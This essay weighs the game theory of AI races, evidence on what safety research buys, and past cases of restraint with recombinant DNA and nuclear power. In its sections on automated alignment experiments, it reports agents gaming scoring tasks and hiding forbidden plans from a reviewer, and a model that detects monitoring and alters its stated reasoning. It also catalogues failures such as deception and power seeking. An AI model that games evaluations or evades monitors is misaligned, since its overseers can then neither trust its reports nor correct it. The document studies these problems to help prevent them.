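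Enmity can change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if coming first isn't a large advantage, or if a disaster would damage the economy the firm depends on. An agreement to share the winner's profits should also reduce enmity.

Some behavioural evidence supports the basic mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Company boards and governments make decisions under very different conditions from a laboratory game, but the result suggests that rivals who are losing may be more dangerous than the leader.

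### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

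This complicates the case for limiting compute, one of the main proposals for slowing AI. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. But when there are few firms, they can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses. A compute cap could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms. The cap could still be a good idea, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure the risk once AGI arrives, and a later arrival gives governments and outside researchers more time.

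Firms can sometimes gain by committing to go slowly. If one firm convincingly promises to spend more on safety, its competitors have less to fear and slow down too. A cautious public project can have the same effect. The Harris School article adds that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve them of the pressure to cut safety.

The effect of extra competitors depends on the model, though. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who threaten everyone's survival if their activity crosses an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Merging companies is therefore an uncertain way to reduce risk, and it would also concentrate power.

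### When slowing down is the best reply

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. People often describe the AI race this way. Carlsmith thinks this description may make the situation look harder than it is. In his example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly.

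Let a world order led by your country be worth 1 to you, one led by the rival v, and extinction 0. Suppose that going slowly together leads to something midway between the two orders, worth (1 + v)/2. If the rival is going slowly, you should too whenever

0.9 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.5,

which is true if v is above about 0.11. If the rival rushes, you should rush as well. The table shows your expected payoffs, assuming that each country has an even chance of winning when both rush:

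| You | Rival | If v = 0.5 | If v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Rush | Slow | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slow | Rush | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rush | Rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |

When v is 0, rushing is better for you whatever the rival does, and if the rival has the same preferences, this is a prisoner's dilemma. When v is 0.5, each side's best choice is to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both sides can then keep to a slowdown without punishment, as long as each expects the other to do so.

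That expectation has to be fairly strong. At v = 0.5, a side should go slowly if it thinks its rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same. At v = 0.2, the threshold is 84 percent. Inspections can give each side this confidence even when neither wants to cheat.

False beliefs can destroy the arrangement. A leader who thinks that rushing carries a 5 percent risk, whoever does it, and that going slowly carries 1 percent will go slowly only if v is above 0.92. A leader who sees no risk has no reason to slow down, however dangerous AI really is. Values can also destroy the arrangement. A leader who considers the rival's order far worse than extinction, with v below −0.8, would rather have both countries rush than have both go slowly. Carlsmith warns that a country with such values wouldn't even want to sign an agreement, which makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

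*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a version of the race in which a pause leaves the world as it is. If your rival pauses and you build alone, you gain W if the AI stays under control and lose D if it doesn't, so pausing is better when the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The harm from losing the race isn't in the formula because a rival who pauses can't win. If you doubt that the rival has paused, though, that harm matters, and the worse it is, the more confident you need to be in the rival's pause before you stop.

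*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, every player's payoff includes the same catastrophe term, which cancels when a player compares waiting with deploying, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster doesn't deter anyone. This is right if a player's choice doesn't affect the chance of disaster. In Carlsmith's example it does, because rushing while the rival goes slowly raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent.

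### Seeing what the rival does

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with two company leaders who seem to want a joint pause. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate pausing if every competitor did too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In the paper's model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though that point may still be dangerous. In one of the paper's illustrative examples, firms stop after a cumulative risk of 22 percent if their profits don't depend on who is ahead, but the risk can reach 78 percent if they do.

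If firms learn slowly that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, which makes disaster certain. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, so each would prefer to stop second. Both firms also race to disaster if each thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust between them is moderate, somewhat faster detection can even do harm at first, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

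Information was harmful in the 2013 model because teams chose once and could use it only to decide how much safety to give up. Here, a firm can use information to respond to a rival's restraint. An inspection regime can therefore support a pause by showing that a rival has stopped, but it may intensify the race if it shows that the rival is just behind.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also allow firms to pause and resume. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety advances at its own speed, g. While the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, both firms face a hazard, λ. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the hazard is constant, there are three possible outcomes:

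| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of the maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by waiting. The firms in this model care only about profit, so any concern for the rest of humanity would make pacing easier still.

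Even when pacing is possible, it may fail if firms start too late. A firm that has advanced far beyond the level it knows how to control faces a long and dangerous wait for safety to catch up, and prefers to keep racing. So rivals will find it easier to agree to stop close to that level. Firms can also cheat by developing a model in secret, and the longer they can do this before anyone notices, the larger the lead they can gain. Independent evaluators inside the companies would catch this sooner.

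### Burning a lead, dropping out and sabotage

A front-runner may have little lead to use for safety work if its rivals are also racing to gain such a lead, as Carlsmith points out. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up, after which both advance capabilities only as fast as safety. If the rival would instead keep racing, the leader's payoff from slowing down is about 1.5 percent lower than from racing immediately, so it doesn't slow down. Giving up a lead for safety therefore works best when the rival then slows down too, though a leader who values safety for its own sake might slow down even if its rival wouldn't.

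Dropping out means slowing or stopping even though rivals will overtake you. Carlsmith lists several reasons to do so, such as reducing the pressure on others or refusing to be the one who destroys humanity. A company that drops out can also spend more on safety research and share the results with everyone. But whoever stays in the race still creates danger. In his two-country example, the risk is 55 percent if both countries rush and are equally likely to win, and it rises to 60 percent if the more careful one drops out.

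That assumes only the winner's AI matters. Carlsmith notes that the two countries' alignment efforts might fail independently. If both build superintelligence and either failure kills everyone, the risk is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80 percent. Dropping out then reduces the risk to 60 percent. If success by both leads to the midway world, dropping out is better for you whenever v is above a third, even if the rival keeps rushing. So whether a careful developer should leave the race depends heavily on whether a second superintelligence adds danger.

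*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a more forceful approach, in which countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or destroy the data centres of any project that comes close. This could make slowing down the best choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose v is 0, and a successful attack returns both countries to the slow path and lowers the payoff of the one that rushed by a further 0.1. Rushing is then no longer worthwhile if the attack succeeds more than a third of the time. If v is −0.5, the attack must succeed at least 73 percent of the time, so deterrence has to be more reliable between countries that are more hostile to each other.

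Carlsmith sees an advantage in this approach because it could grow out of existing rivalries without a treaty, but considers it dangerously unstable. It works only if countries fail to find good defences against sabotage. A country that hides or hardens its data centres can upset the balance, and a country that fears its rival is about to do this has a reason to attack early. Attacks could also lead to war between great powers. Sabotage might be useful as a penalty for breaking an agreement, but it's a poor substitute for the agreement itself.

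### The case for racing

If a rival will rush to build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, restraint by the more careful country only changes who builds it. In Carlsmith's example, that restraint raises the risk of extinction from 50 to 60 percent, and any survivors live under the rival's rule. If the rival is authoritarian, superintelligence might let it make that rule permanent.

An agreement may not stop a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in the post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that governments which understand AI well enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean being left behind forever, so they would be very strongly tempted to break out of a treaty. In the same post, Hunter Ash objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Countries can own nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if attacked. Ash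 argues that a country that has kept its promise not to build superintelligence could not retaliate in this way against a rival that secretly builds one and switches it on. A model by RAND, a US research organisation, likewise suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

Supporters of racing can also say that a lead makes later restraint possible. Carlsmith describes a 2024 strategy by Amodei in which a coalition of democracies uses rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a common system for governing AI. The coalition can't do this if it has fallen behind. Competition also need not reduce safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools.

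These arguments are persuasive against one country slowing down alone while a determined rival is close behind, but much weaker against both slowing down. Whether China or any other rival would rush regardless is a factual question, and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the United States and China are in a real race. In a stag hunt, assuming that a rival will rush can also cause it to rush, because it sees you rushing and concludes that it must too.

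The careful country may not stay careful, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems unacceptable, and that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. With Carlsmith's numbers, if v is 0.5, letting the rival win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to you. You would then rather win yourself at any extinction risk below 80 percent, even if you started racing because you were safer than the rival and have since become more dangerous.

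The argument about authoritarian rule is harder to answer. Someone who puts v at 0 is in a prisoner's dilemma and can't rely on trust. But the outcome is still worth 0.45 if both countries go slowly and only 0.25 if both rush, so the concern is more a reason to insist on inspections and penalties than to refuse a deal. If nobody can detect a secret project in time, the case for racing becomes much stronger. Carlsmith sees some hope for detection because frontier AI needs a great deal of compute from a very specific supply chain, which inspectors could monitor.

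### Sharing safety methods with rivals

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that AI companies could avoid a race to the bottom by working together on safety research. Better safety methods make AI safer if developers behave as before, but developers may respond by taking more risks, just as people in Jones's model run AI for longer when it is safer.

In the 2013 model, how much a shared method reduces the risk depends on what the method does. With two teams that can see each other's capability, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk starts at 42 percent. If the method halves the speed that teams lose for each unit of safety, the risk falls to 23 percent, because the leader can take more care and still stay ahead. Suppose the method instead halves the chance of disaster at every level of safety. The risk would fall to 21 percent if the teams didn't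 change their behaviour. But a team that skips safety altogether now has an even chance of success, so the trailing team is more tempted to skip it. The leader then has to cut safety to stay ahead, and the risk falls only to 33 percent.

The effect can be worse in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, a hazard of 1.2 is high enough that firms pace themselves and face no risk. If a new method cuts the hazard to 0.4, only racing is sustainable, and disaster is certain to happen eventually. If the firms also shared research that raised safety progress to 90 percent of the maximum speed, pacing would again become the only outcome.

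Sharing methods may also make rival systems more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more correlated. If two systems would fail for the same reasons, adding the second to the race creates less extra danger, so its developer has less reason to stay out. However, if a race does happen, it is more dangerous when the two systems have independent flaws. The paper also finds that firms sometimes wait too long to deploy because they want to learn from a rival's experiments.

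These results are theoretical, and none measures how AI companies actually respond to better safety methods. Companies' responses fully offset the benefit of these methods only under fairly special conditions, so sharing them probably reduces risk on balance, especially when it makes safety cheaper. Companies should be more careful with methods that mainly make cutting corners less dangerous, which are best shared together with an agreed limit on speed.

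## What safety research has been shown to buy

No study measures how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. That would require comparing how dangerous a future system would be with the research and without it, and nobody can observe either. The rates of progress in Gan's and Bostrom's models are judgments and assumptions, not measurements.

The nearest thing to an estimate of how much safety research improves the chance of a good outcome is a pair of guesses. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era opinion piece in Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt recounts a debate with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thought the search for solutions might raise the chance of aligned, controllable AI from 1 percent to 2 percent. Hunt thought the rise was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Both guesses are a doubling,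 but the increase Yampolskiy suggested is ten billion times larger than Hunt's.

We can measure the money, labour and compute that go into safety research, and how much the research changes the behaviour of existing models. Neither measurement shows how much risk the research avoids, but both limit what we can reasonably assume about it.

### Money, people and compute

Philanthropic funders gave about $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are rough sums of public grants and stated plans. They double-count some money that one funder gives through another, and they leave out company and government spending. Even the larger total is about 0.6 percent of the $310 billion a year that Jones's model supports for the United States in most cases.

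About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 of them did technical research, and the rest worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The count misses many university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety, and it includes some staff of broader institutes who spend only part of their time on it. Its figure of 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined is probably too low. But the true number may not be very large, as *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

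The technical safety workforce has grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If safety research depends mainly on people, it is falling behind quickly.

The best figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how AI companies divide their compute.

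That 6 percent leaves out the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers. If Anthropic's split was similar, it used about 3 percent of all its compute for safety. That is less than the 5 percent that Gan assumes for a lab at full speed and that the AI Futures Project suggests as a starting minimum. In Gan's formula, a lab that uses 3 percent of its compute for safety learns only about 11 percent less each month than one that uses 5 percent.

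The figure covers one company for one week, and it depends on what the company counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor these numbers, which would help if they can also examine how the company defines safety.

Publications are a poorer measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other topics. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a list of papers isn't equivalent to a company's blog. Companies can also do a lot of capability research that they never publish.

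### How the safety tax changes as AI improves

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about AI strategy, has pointed out that the safety tax, or how much safety research a system requires, changes with the system's capability. For weak systems the tax is low, because developers can let a system fail and then fix it. It rises when a system can hide its faults or do lasting damage before anyone notices, since the safety methods then have to work the first time. It may fall again later, if developers have good methods that carry over to new systems and can trust AI to help with the work.

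The longest delay that safety requires at any one level of capability matters more than the average delay. Suppose developers pass through four levels, and building safely delays them by zero, one, six and one months. The average delay is two months, but a company willing to wait three months at each level would still skip some of the safety work at the third, which is the dangerous one. A company with a six-month lead could complete that work, but only if it had not used any of its lead at earlier levels.

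Automation can raise or lower the peak. Say the next level needs 12 months of capability work and 18 months of safety work at human speed, and that both start at the same time. The safety tax is then the extra time that the safety work takes. These numbers are invented:

| Capability research speeds up | Safety research speeds up | Capability work takes | Safety work takes | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
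| Not at all | Not at all | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 3 times | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 2 times | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2 times | 4 times | 6 months | 4.5 months | None |

The tax is a six-month delay in both the first and third rows, but it is much harder to accept in the third, because a careless rival working at the same speed could advance two levels in that time, compared with half a level in the first. If AI speeds up safety research more than capability research, as in the last row, the tax disappears.

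This strengthens the case for a hold, during which capability research would be idle. But the table is optimistic because it assumes safety researchers can start before the new system exists. If half their work has to wait until they can study that system, the tax in the last row is 2.25 months instead of none.

### Agents working on a problem with a clear score

Whether AI will speed up safety research more than capability research is partly an empirical question, and experiments in 2026 have begun to address the effect on safety research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weak model to train a stronger one. People may one day face a similar problem in supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score is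 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because they could invent new methods while the humans were adjusting earlier ones, but the improvement is still very large for the price.

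The gains carried over unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Another test used one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. When the researchers tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

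Wen and colleagues suspect that their method of drawing out the larger model's judgments was too simple, and they tested only one idea, so a better attempt might succeed. But a method that closes most of the gap on a small model can evidently help very little on a production one. Gan's models allow for this kind of fading.

Some agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them to find out. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems have no single objective score.

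### Ten known failures

Other work has applied agents to more familiar faults. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. A larger study followed in August. Its first version had the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which the authors later narrowed. In the revised version, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten problems:

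| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when under pressure |
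| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared the results. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score it closed, as a fraction combined across three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues barred methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any that made the small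 model significantly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against a single benchmark did not produce gains that carried over, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

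Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged two and a half years in the field and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150.

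Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison of the researchers and the agents, because the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck raised it somewhat. Researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

The most striking comparison is on deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. The experiment is good evidence that trying many ideas cheaply works when a computer can score them, but weak evidence that the agents have better ideas than a good researcher.

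The agents also drew much of their material from human research. About 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. In a test they ran only once, Chen and colleagues removed the initial review of earlier research, and the agents closed 21 percent of the sycophancy gap instead of 29 percent. Agents may therefore achieve less on problems that people have hardly studied.

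### Aligning a stronger successor

A hold in which AI does safety research would need agents to help align systems more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training.

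The result is encouraging, but the student was only slightly stronger than the teacher, scoring 158 against 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Sonnet 5 was also using the same audit that produced the final score to improve the model. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure because it used only about 2,400 training examples. Production training must address far more than ten failures, so this figure is weak evidence of how much effort aligning a whole model would take. The experiment also did not test whether the gains would last through further large-scale training on other tasks.

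Capability research is becoming cheaper as well. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents turned a raw language model into a general assistant in 104 hours for about $12,000. It scored 67.3 on the tests used during development and 48.2 on tests held back until the end. The assistant released by the model's own developer scored 66.5 and 47.9. The task was different, so these studies can't establish whether AI speeds up safety or capability research more. But agents can already do useful work of both kinds for similar sums.

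Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. That would put developers in the third row of the safety-tax table. The April and August results therefore support spending more on automated safety research, but they don't show that the safety tax will fall.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to watch

OpenAI reported mixed safety results for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026. The share of misaligned outcomes in one internal computer-use test fell from 18.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 3.4 percent for Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But OpenAI said that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. In tests of its ability to evade oversight, the model began to detect monitoring and changed its explanations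 in response.

The first result probably reflects a real improvement. If the test caught every misaligned outcome in the older model, it would have to miss about 82 percent of Astra's for the two models to be equally misaligned. Some of the measured drop could still come from Astra behaving better when it recognises a test.

The second result is worse than it may seem, because developers rely on a model's written reasoning to detect misconduct they didn't think to test for and to supervise automated safety research. In the August study, a monitor that read the agents' reasoning found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheaters resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its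 reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

A safety method can lose value as AI improves, even if the research behind it is sound. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitoring hasn't stopped working. But estimates of safety progress should subtract such losses.

### Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Some critics think safety research makes the problem worse. Hunt argues that imperfect safety work enables irresponsible development, because companies keep going, believing that someone will have a solution in time. A more technical objection is that many safety methods also make AI more useful. The April experiment is an example, since its score measured only how well the strong model performed. A method that gets good work out of a model whose answers people can't check would be valuable to any AI company.

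The August study didn't guard against this either. Its capability tests screened out methods that made a model less capable, but a method that made it more capable would have passed.

The side effect has to be large to cancel the benefit, though. Suppose a safety project reduces the hazard of a dangerous step by 10 percent but brings that step forward by one month. If a month of other safety research would have reduced the hazard by 1 percent, the project still reduces it by about 9 percent. It would have to bring the step forward by about ten months to cancel its benefit. In a race the loss could be greater, because the lost month may also have been part of a developer's lead.

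*Athanor* weakens the objection further, since companies can automate capability research without first learning how from safety researchers. Hunt's version is persuasive only if companies would stop without safety research, because if they would continue anyway, reducing it would leave them with more dangerous systems.

Safety research can also advance capability, which is a good reason to choose projects carefully. Better tests and monitoring tools probably add less to capability than new training methods do. This side effect also affects how early to commit money. In his paper on the allocation of compute, Gan finds that fixing a safety budget before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the work also advances capability.

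### What money can't buy quickly

More funding helps most when researchers can divide the work. If one researcher would take ten years on average to find an idea by chance, ten researchers searching independently would take one year on average. But if the work is a series of ten steps that each depend on the one before, ten researchers may hardly be faster than one.

AI agents complicate this because copies of the same model don't search independently. The four agents in *Athanor* settled on one recipe early and tested few alternatives. In the April experiment, agents that didn't start with different directions quickly chose similar ideas and made much less progress. The August study found no link between the variety of ideas and the final score, so similar ideas may matter less when many small improvements are available. But a thousand copies are unlikely to make as much progress as a thousand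 researchers on a problem that needs an unusual idea.

Slow experiments are a harder problem. The August agents could test about 150 methods for each failure because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods. With enough money, a company could run all 150 tests at once and finish in three days, but then the agents couldn't use the results of one test to design the next. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers run only the most promising ones.

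Researchers also need access to the systems that matter. The successor experiment required an unreleased version of Opus 4.8, and researchers found the April method's weakness only when they tried it on a production model. A donor can't buy either kind of access for a university, and no one can study a system that doesn't exist yet.

This objection is largely right, and it is a reason not to rely on funding alone. Early funding is still useful because researchers take time to train and tools take time to build, and both will be needed when stronger systems arrive. The money will achieve the most if any extra time comes while researchers have access to a system worth studying.

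### Failures that nobody is testing for

All the experiments improved behaviour that researchers already knew how to measure, but a catastrophe could come from behaviour they don't yet know how to measure. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic said that its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets.

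*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes why automated research could make this worse. AI systems might sabotage the research, or report that they could not find a solution. The paper is mainly about the possibility that honest research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. Much of alignment research depends on judgment that is hard to check, so developers could become confident in a system that is not aligned.

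Such errors would limit what testing can achieve. If there is a 10 percent chance that the research contains an undetected fatal mistake, the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 percent, however good the rest of the work is. More research of the same kind wouldn't reduce that risk, and could raise it if the results persuaded a company to end a pause too early.

Improvements sometimes extend beyond the tests used to produce them. In the August study, they carried over to an unseen benchmark and, for almost every failure, to longer conversations with an automated auditor. But the new tests still covered the same ten failures.

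Chen and colleagues propose some ways to widen the search for failures. Researchers could train a model on the record of earlier generations of AI to predict what new failures the next generation will have. They could estimate the chance of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. They could also turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test, so that agents can start work on it quickly. This last method would shorten the time between an incident and a fix, but it needs an incident to start from, so it can't help with a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

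## What past restraint and catch-up data show

Delay gives safety researchers more time only if people can hold back a technology that others badly want. Societies have done this before, sometimes for decades. But AI may be harder to hold back than reactors or viruses, because developers who are behind can catch up by copying, and better algorithms let people do more with the same chips.

### A seven-month pause in genetics

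In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from E. coli, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the new DNA into living bacteria, but another scientist worried about the danger, and Berg decided not to go ahead. By 1973, new methods had made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to stop three types of experiment until they had assessed the risks. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everyone complied, although some scientists disagreed with the request and nobody enforced it.

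The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 replaced it with safety guidelines. The guidelines required stricter precautions for riskier experiments and banned a few altogether. The US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of funding. Companies didn't have to follow them, but did so more rigorously than most universities.

The pause delayed some promising research, but scientists made some use of the time. They agreed on better laboratory procedures, which were also useful for other work, and called for strains of E. coli that couldn't survive in the wild. The strains researchers developed were hardier than people believed, but the danger was close to non-existent.

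Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop, but much weaker evidence that their precautions would have prevented a disaster. Grace imagines that a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance. The procedures halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped for longer if the risk had looked worse. Several noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. A significant minority believed nobody should ever constrain science. Many wanted to keep outside regulators away, which gave them a reason to act but also to appear more in control than they were.

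The circumstances were favourable, too. The field was small, leading scientists organised the pause themselves, and the experiments that worried them were about to happen. Grace found little sign that the scientists prepared for dangers more than a few years away. This suggests that people may find it easier to agree on a pause at a capability they can already see than on a slowdown years in advance. But waiting can also make a pause harder to agree on. Berg thought people lost interest in banning the research once they saw it could make money, and AI companies are already well past that point.

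### Decades of restraint without much learning

Nuclear power is an example of much longer restraint. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of case studies, Jeffrey Heninger describes how the United States nearly stopped building reactors without ever banning them. Regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, the country had built no reactors begun after 1978 except for two units begun in 2013.

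Heninger estimates the loss by supposing that nuclear power, under better regulation, replaced coal for a fifth of US electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would save around 20,000 lives and $16 billion in direct costs a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would save about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money.

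Other countries restrained nuclear power through political decisions. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94 percent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new plants. Germany decided that year to phase out its reactors. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $3.4 billion in operating costs and climate damage and 1,100 deaths each year. The benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion.

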